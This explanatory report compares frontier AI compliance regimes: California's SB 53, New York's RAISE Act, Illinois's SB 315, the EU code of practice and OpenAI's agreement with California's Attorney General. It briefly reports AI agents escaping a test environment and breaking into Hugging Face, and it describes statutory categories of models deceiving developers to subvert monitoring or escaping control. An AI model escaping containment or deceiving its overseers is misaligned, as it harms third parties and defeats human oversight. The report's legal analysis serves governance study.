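# Compliance frameworks for frontier AI: governance between voluntary company policy and binding law

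## What lies between a company's safety policy and a binding law?

A compliance framework for frontier AI is a document that describes how the developer of a highly capable AI model manages severe risks, and that the law requires the developer to publish and follow. Before California legislated in 2025, the governance of the most advanced models rested largely on voluntary commitments, as Brookings noted in *What is California's AI safety law?* Since then, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required or invited developers to document how they manage risks. Anthropic responded with a Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI with a Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies kept their older voluntary policies, so each now has two documents that cover much the same risks but differ in legal standing.

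Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses training compute as a proxy. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

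The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Everyday harms from chatbots, such as bad medical advice, fall outside the definition.

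A voluntary safety policy is a document, not required by law, in which a company says how it will manage risks on this scale. Most such policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous without stronger protection, and describe the protection the company intends to have ready by the time a model reaches them.

### From the first policies to SB 53

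Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined capability levels with matching safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

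Also in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. Four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The Seoul commitments created an expectation that several large firms met, but no public body could compel the others to publish.

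California's legislature tried to make safety protocols compulsory the same year. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of large models to create protocols against catastrophes. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. They would also have needed the ability to shut their models down. The bill would have set up a state Board of Frontier Models, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have added third-party audits from 2028.

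Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and wanted any framework to be based on empirical study of how AI capabilities develop. He still wrote that "[s]afety protocols must be adopted" and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, so he was not rejecting regulation as such.

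Newsom then convened a working group of academics and other experts, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. One of the report's principles was that policymakers should draw on industry expertise and recognise leading safety practices. The legislature copied that principle almost word for word into the opening findings of SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Three leading members of the group described the law as a move towards "trust but verify" in the California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

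SB 53 is a much smaller law than SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it "very light-touch" and listed the changes legislators had made to meet opposition, including dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53 still sorts models by the computing power used to train them, an approach Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

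In SB 53, the legislature also found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" on their own initiative, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. It therefore made the practice compulsory for the largest developers. Shortly before the Act took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic, which had supported the bill, announced that it would use its compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of best practice, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

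### Four questions that sort the instruments

An intermediate instrument is an arrangement in which a public body requires, recognises or negotiates commitments that the company largely writes. Four questions help to distinguish it from a purely voluntary policy and from a conventional statute: who writes the content, who requires the document to exist, who can change it and how, and who can punish a breach.

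| Instrument | Who writes the content | Who requires it | Who can change it, and how | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safety policy | The company | Nobody | The company, whenever it likes | Nobody, for the breach alone |
| Compliance framework under SB 53 | The company, on ten topics that the Act lists | The State of California | The company, which must publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days | A court, in a suit that only the state's Attorney General can bring |
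| EU code of practice | Independent experts write the code; each company that signs writes its own framework under it | The AI Act imposes the underlying duties; signing the code is optional | EU bodies can update the code; the company updates its own framework within the code's terms | The European Commission, through fines under the AI Act |
| Negotiated agreement (OpenAI and California, 2025) | The company and the Attorney General together | No statute; the Attorney General made it a condition of not opposing a transaction | Neither side alone; only both together can end it | A San Francisco court, which decides disputes |
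| Statute that prescribes tests | The legislature, or an agency with power to make rules | The legislature | The legislature by amendment, or the agency by a new rule | The regulator, prosecutor or court that the statute designates |

A company can change its voluntary policy without anyone's permission. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It argued that a developer who stops alone merely falls behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the change but later came to view it more favourably, stressed that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and added new public reports on risk.

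Nobody can punish a company simply for departing from a policy that no law requires, but a company that misdescribes its safeguards to the public may break laws against deception. In its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, California alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies and that its assurances about monitoring and secure test environments misled customers and the public (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

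In Europe, the EU's AI Act sets the duties, and a provider may sign the code of practice to show that it meets them. A company with customers in both Europe and North America can be subject to both the EU's rules and California's. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for laboratory staff, treats the two sets of rules as jointly governing OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

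A public official needs some leverage over a company before the two can negotiate an agreement. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) controlled by its nonprofit parent. California's Attorney General supervises charities that hold assets in the state. He and his counterpart in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, could have complicated or even stopped the plan, as The San Francisco Standard reported in *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025).

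The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, has 28 clauses, several of which concern safety. The new corporation's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when it decides safety and security matters. The nonprofit's safety committee keeps the power to halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, and the nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's authority. In return, the Attorney General agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware obtained similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the corporation's board within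 a year.

Much of this was already OpenAI's practice. The committee's powers came from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, and a board can ordinarily repeal its own resolutions. After October 2025, OpenAI could no longer do so without notifying a public official, and it could not leave the agreement without his consent. The memorandum is therefore stricter than SB 53 about who can change the commitments.

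No American law on catastrophic AI risk is a pure example of the bottom row of the table. Brookings contrasts California's approach with China's, where the state requires algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments for certain models, and describes the Chinese rules as more prescriptive and centralised. SB 1047 would have moved California some way in that direction by requiring a shutdown capability and creating a state board, but developers would still have written their own safety protocols.

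### Why "intermediate" can mislead

A compliance framework under California's SB 53 is legally binding. Under the Act, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The legislature left the framework's content open. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill prescribes no particular standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

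Suppose one developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for help with biological weapons before any employee uses it, and another commits only to testing before public release. If both let staff use an untested model, only the first has broken its framework. The Act binds both companies equally to their frameworks, but how much safety it secures depends on what each chose to write. A critic could fairly object that this encourages cautious drafters to promise little, because the Act sets no minimum level of protection for the ten topics.

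The company may also weaken its framework after publication, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic accurately wrote that the law prevents developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly", since they can still abandon them openly. Anthropic published its own February 2026 revision with a long explanation, although no law required one for a voluntary policy, so the rule on changes would probably make the most difference to a company less willing to explain itself.

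### Attorneys general and civil penalties

A state attorney general in the United States is the government's lawyer, who investigates suspected breaches of state law and sues in the name of the public. This is why the plaintiff in the case against OpenAI is "The People of the State of California". California's voters elect their attorney general, currently Rob Bonta. An attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas a safety regulator such as an aviation authority may inspect a firm routinely and approve a product before anyone uses it. Bonta can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give testimony, and he can sue, but a judge or jury decides whether the company broke the law. In September 2025 he described his approach to ChatGPT's safety to The San Francisco Standard as "We leave it to them for the how", a description that also fits SB 53.

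A civil penalty is money a court orders a lawbreaker to pay the state. It requires no criminal conviction, unlike a criminal fine, and it does not compensate victims, as damages do. Under SB 53, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The sums are far smaller under California's Unfair Competition Law, a much broader statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the OpenAI case, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

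Money is often the lesser part of such a case. A court can also issue an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it, and disgorgement, which makes the company give up profits from its wrongdoing. Bonta has asked for both, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

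Only the Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty, so private parties have to rely on other laws. In the same month as the state's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks, as its title indicates, court orders under that broader statute.

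## How does a state law make a company's own framework binding?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to comply with its own framework and lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from any that does not. Breaking a promise in the framework therefore has the same legal consequence as breaking a rule in the statute. Many of the bill's other provisions make these promises public or help expose breaches.

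### Who has duties

The Act divides developers into two tiers, frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The definition counts the computing power a developer intends to use as well as the power it has already used, so a company can take on duties before it finishes its model. The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large corporate group belongs to the upper tier. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions but sold very little stays in the lower tier.

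Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not punish whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must have a framework, and the Act's civil penalty applies only to them, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the Act without risking that penalty.

Most businesses that use AI fall outside both tiers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's definition excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model. California's definition has the same wording, so it should exclude them too.

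The legislature expected these definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, with the aim that the upper tier cover "well-resourced" developers. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to amend the Act to change the definitions.

### What the framework must cover

The Act defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

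1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and whether the mitigations are adequate, when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and test how well the mitigations work;
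6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

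The references to internal use close a large gap. Under the Act, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside tester does not count. A company could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months without deploying it or having to file a public report, but its framework would still have to address the danger from that use.

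A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so the review need not change anything. The Act's list of punishable violations does not include missing a review, but the Attorney General could still seek a penalty if the company's framework promised a yearly review, a promise that item 6 more or less encourages.

The Act requires a company to publish and justify any "material" change to its framework within 30 days, but it does not define "material". It also sets no standard for the justification and no waiting period before a change takes effect. On a literal reading, a company could lower a safeguard on 1 March, release a model on 2 March, and publish and justify the change on 31 March. The Attorney General might argue that the old version, still on the company's website, misled the public in the meantime.

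### What the public sees and what only the state sees

By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on it. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a new model.

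These summaries give outsiders their best chance to check whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework commits the company to outside testing of every model, and the report on its latest model mentions no outside evaluators, a reader can spot the discrepancy without inside knowledge. But the Act requires only summaries, and a company whose framework doesn't require outside testing can truthfully report that no outsiders were involved without contradicting that framework.

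A company may redact parts of the framework or the report when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. It does not have to send the full version to the state, so an investigator who doubts a redaction would have to demand the original.

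Assessments of internal use are confidential. A large frontier developer sends summaries of them to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and California's public-records law does not apply. According to a California Legislature analysis, a late amendment removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. In its findings, the legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The secrecy also prevents the public from checking how well a company follows the part of its framework that governs unreleased models.

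### Incidents and whistleblowers

A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

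Only the last of these can occur before any harm is done. A theft of model weights that injures nobody does not qualify by itself.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers. From 1 January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

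SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a laboratory, so the state depends heavily on what employees are willing to disclose. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

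Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an unrelated product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the legislature dropped contractors from the new protections late in the bill's passage. These limits matter because the person who notices a broken commitment may not be on the safety team.

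The protections are fairly strong for the people they cover. A large frontier developer must run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share each disclosure at the next quarterly report to its officers and directors, except those the disclosure accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

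### Honesty, and the limits of what the law fixes

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also tell the truth about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. Neither rule is limited to documents the Act requires, so on its face each would also cover a blog post or an interview.

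The exception protects a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive sincerely believes that safety tests are complete and announces this without asking the team that runs them. She acted in good faith, but a court could easily find the statement unreasonable. If the team had wrongly assured her in writing that the tests were done, the exception would probably apply to her, though a court might still ask whether the company as a whole had been reasonable.

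SB 53 sets the topics a company must address, the deadlines it must meet and its duty to be honest with the public. The company chooses its own danger thresholds, tests and acceptable level of risk. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk specifies how much harm counts, but it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", without giving a probability. One developer might refuse to release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to harm on that scale, while another accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance. The Act does not forbid either release. It also does not forbid a company to release a model that has crossed the company's own threshold, unless the company's framework rules that out.

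The text of SB 53 does not really support Brookings's description of its catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Under a duty of care, a court could ask whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions, whatever its own documents promised. The legislature mentions due care only in the Act's opening findings, as something on which collective safety will partly depend, and no operative section requires it. Brookings is more persuasive in observing that much of the Act codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow.

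### Two invented frameworks

Two imaginary companies, Harrow and Linden, illustrate the consequences. Both are large frontier developers, and each has published a framework that addresses all ten topics.

| Topic | Harrow's framework | Linden's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Follows a named risk-management standard and lists every departure from it | Takes relevant standards into account |
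| Thresholds | A model is dangerous if novices using it complete at least 20% more steps of a biology test than novices using only the internet | Considers whether a model could significantly increase catastrophic risk |
| Mitigations | Does not release a dangerous model until its filters block 99% of a fixed set of harmful requests | Applies safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Review | A safety committee votes before release and before more than 50 employees use a model | Senior leaders consider the safety evidence before major decisions |
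| Third parties | An outside laboratory tests every model for three weeks before release | Consults outside experts where appropriate |
| Updates | Reviews the framework every six months; treats any five-point rise on the biology test as a substantial change to a model | Updates the framework as the science develops; judges changes to models case by case |
| Weight security | Two named officers must approve every copy | Maintains strong security practices |
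| Incidents | Begins an investigation within four hours of an alert | Responds promptly to incidents |
| Governance | A safety officer reports to the board every month | Gives suitable staff responsibility for safety |
| Internal use | Runs the biology test before any employee uses a model | Monitors internal use in proportion to the risk |

Each company now trains a model that helps novices complete 25% more steps of the biology test, and each company's filters block 96% of the harmful requests. A competitor is about to launch, and both companies release their models at once. Harrow has given its outside laboratory one week with its model, while Linden has consulted nobody.

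Harrow has broken its framework twice, since its filters fell short of 99% and the outside laboratory did not get the required three weeks. The Attorney General could prove both breaches from Harrow's own records, without calling an expert on biological weapons. Linden's leaders looked at the evidence and decided that 96% was proportionate and that outside advice was not appropriate this time. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that they were wrong on matters the framework leaves to their judgement. Only Harrow has clearly broken the law, although Linden's release is no safer and arguably less safe.

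Linden still has some obligations. If its senior leaders never looked at the safety evidence, or nobody monitored how employees used the model, it broke one of its few commitments. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose that no outside evaluator took part. If it advertises the model as "independently tested", and the claim refers to tests for catastrophic risk, it makes a false statement about how it manages that risk. Harrow could have lawfully avoided one of its breaches by lowering the 99% figure before release and publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days. Critics could then have asked about a specific number, which Linden's framework doesn't contain.

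A more ambitious Attorney General might argue that Linden's document is not a compliant framework, which would be a separate violation. The Act requires a company to describe *how* it approaches each topic, and its definition uses the word "protocols", which suggests procedures more than good intentions. The legislature also directed courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The argument is strongest on thresholds, because Linden has not defined any.

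The bill's history favours Linden. Successive versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website show that an earlier draft required developers to describe their testing procedures and other matters "in specific detail". Legislators replaced that phrase with a requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Linden's lawyers would argue that the legislature considered requiring detail and decided against it. A court could plausibly accept this argument for most of Linden's entries and still find that a framework without any threshold is incomplete.

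### How New York and Illinois adapted the model

California's SB 53 has become a template, and two other states have already enacted closely related laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

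The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common concerns of the three laws. Their wording is also similar, with the same computing power threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk, and the same ten topics in the same order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found less agreement in its wider comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026, where governments still disagreed on key definitions and scope.

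| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
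| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same topics | Describe how the company "approaches" the same topics |
| Publishing a material change | Within 30 days, with reasons | The same | The same |
| Reporting an incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | Within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
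| If danger to life is imminent | Within 24 hours | The same | The same |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, with a role for the regulator in agreeing it |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
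| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The words "in detail" may be New York's most important change to the framework duty. They restore something close to the phrase that California's legislators removed, and they would make Linden's document much harder to defend. From January 2027, a company that now publishes one framework for the whole country will have to write it to New York's standard, maintain separate documents, or risk noncompliance.

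The incident reporting deadlines differ in both length and starting point. If a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe an incident has occurred and confirms it on 8 March, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the Act does not define. If discovery means confirmation, the California report is due on 23 March, 19 days after the other two.

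New York has also created an office that is closer to a conventional regulator. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and contact persons. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. This is registration rather than licensing, because the Act does not let the office reject a filing on the grounds that a model is unsafe.

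New York's office can, however, make rules to implement the Act, and the legislature specifically allowed it to consider further reporting requirements, including one that companies send it their frameworks. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reports. New York's office could probably use its power to demand fuller descriptions from a company like Linden. Its power to tell Linden where to set a threshold is much more doubtful, because the examples in the Act all concern information rather than levels of safety.

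Illinois stays closer to California on the framework but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits start in 2028. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois bars cities and counties from regulating AI. California overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

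The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties phased in a year later, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frameworks from 1 January 2028 but sets no separate date for transparency reports. Those reports must summarise risk assessments that a large developer carried out under its framework, so during 2027 a company would seem to have to report on a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice the overlap with California should fill the gap, because a company large enough to face the Illinois duty will normally have a California framework already.

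## How does the European code of practice work?

The EU's code of practice describes one way for a company to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write and follow a risk-management framework, as California's SB 53 requires of large frontier developers. The chapter specifies the framework's contents in far more detail than SB 53 does. The company also promises not to release a model without first judging the risks acceptable, a promise SB 53 does not require.

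### Duties, code and standards

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops the model and places it on the European market. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model secure.

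Systemic risk arises from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act currently presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code. California's threshold is ten times higher. The European duties also apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up with no sales can be subject to all of them.

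Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply details that Article 55 leaves open, such as how much risk is acceptable and how many days count as undue delay. The current code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

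Harmonised standards would have a stronger legal effect than the code. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat it as compliant with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the code does not give a provider this presumption. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until Europe adopts standards for these models.

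### What a signature gives a company

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus on monitoring whether they follow it. Other providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, will know less about what those providers do. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

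Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore find that a signatory followed the code and still breached Article 55.

Fines apply to breaches of the Act, so breaking the code is not an offence in itself. Suppose a signatory reports a cyberattack nine days after learning of its model's involvement, when the code allows five. The Commission would have to show that nine days was an undue delay under Article 55. The five-day limit, which the company had accepted, would be strong but not conclusive evidence. In California, by contrast, a large developer breaks the law simply by missing a deadline in its own framework.

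A signatory may withdraw at any time. It then loses the benefits of the code but must still meet every duty under the Act. If the AI Office updates the code, it will invite the signatories to sign the new text, so an update does not automatically add to their commitments.

Signing the code was most attractive in the first year, because the AI Office promised that, until 2 August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The law firm William Fry warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a two-tier system. The advantage, which has now expired, was smaller than it sounds because the Commission could not yet fine anyone under these rules.

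### From framework to release

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework. It must be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted by other providers. The framework describes how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks, who is responsible for doing so, and how the company will update the document. METR (2025) reads this as requiring the company to explain how it will meet every commitment from risk identification to security. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed.

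The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. If it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 10 April, the framework is due by 27 March. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

Next the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harmful manipulation.

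For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Some tests must be open-ended, since these might uncover unexpected behaviour. The code accepts estimates given as numbers or as verbal ratings such as "moderate", so two companies can both comply with estimates that can't be compared directly.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin in case, for example, tests underestimate the model or someone circumvents its safeguards.

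Linden, the imaginary company that promised only to "consider" whether a model was dangerous, would have to add measurable thresholds to its Californian framework before using it under the European code. Harrow's biology test would probably qualify as a tier, though Harrow would have to explain why it chose 20% rather than 10%.

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model. The company still decides what is acceptable, but it has to defend the decision to a regulator.

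The code requires the full assessment only before release and when something later undermines that assessment. During development, the company can rely on lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points it chooses. If an agent escapes from a test environment before release, its model may therefore not yet have been through the full assessment.

Safety mitigations must withstand attempts to defeat them. The code gives examples, such as filtering a model's outputs or limiting access to vetted users, but requires none of them. It is more specific about security, where the company must plan to resist at least insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. The company does not have to plan for hackers working for a foreign state unless it expects them. A model less capable than one anybody can already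 download is exempt from the security commitment.

### The model report and outside evaluators

The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The company explains in the report, in detail, why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. It also supplies the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Officials need these samples because they cannot judge the quality of a test from its scores alone. The report also includes the principles the model is meant to follow and a high-level account of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

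If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version with its justification for proceeding without delay. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before release.

Outside evaluators must normally also test the model before release. A company is exempt if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator but found none. The evaluator must not depend financially on the company or be under its control. Evaluators' reports go into the Model Report as far as confidentiality allows.

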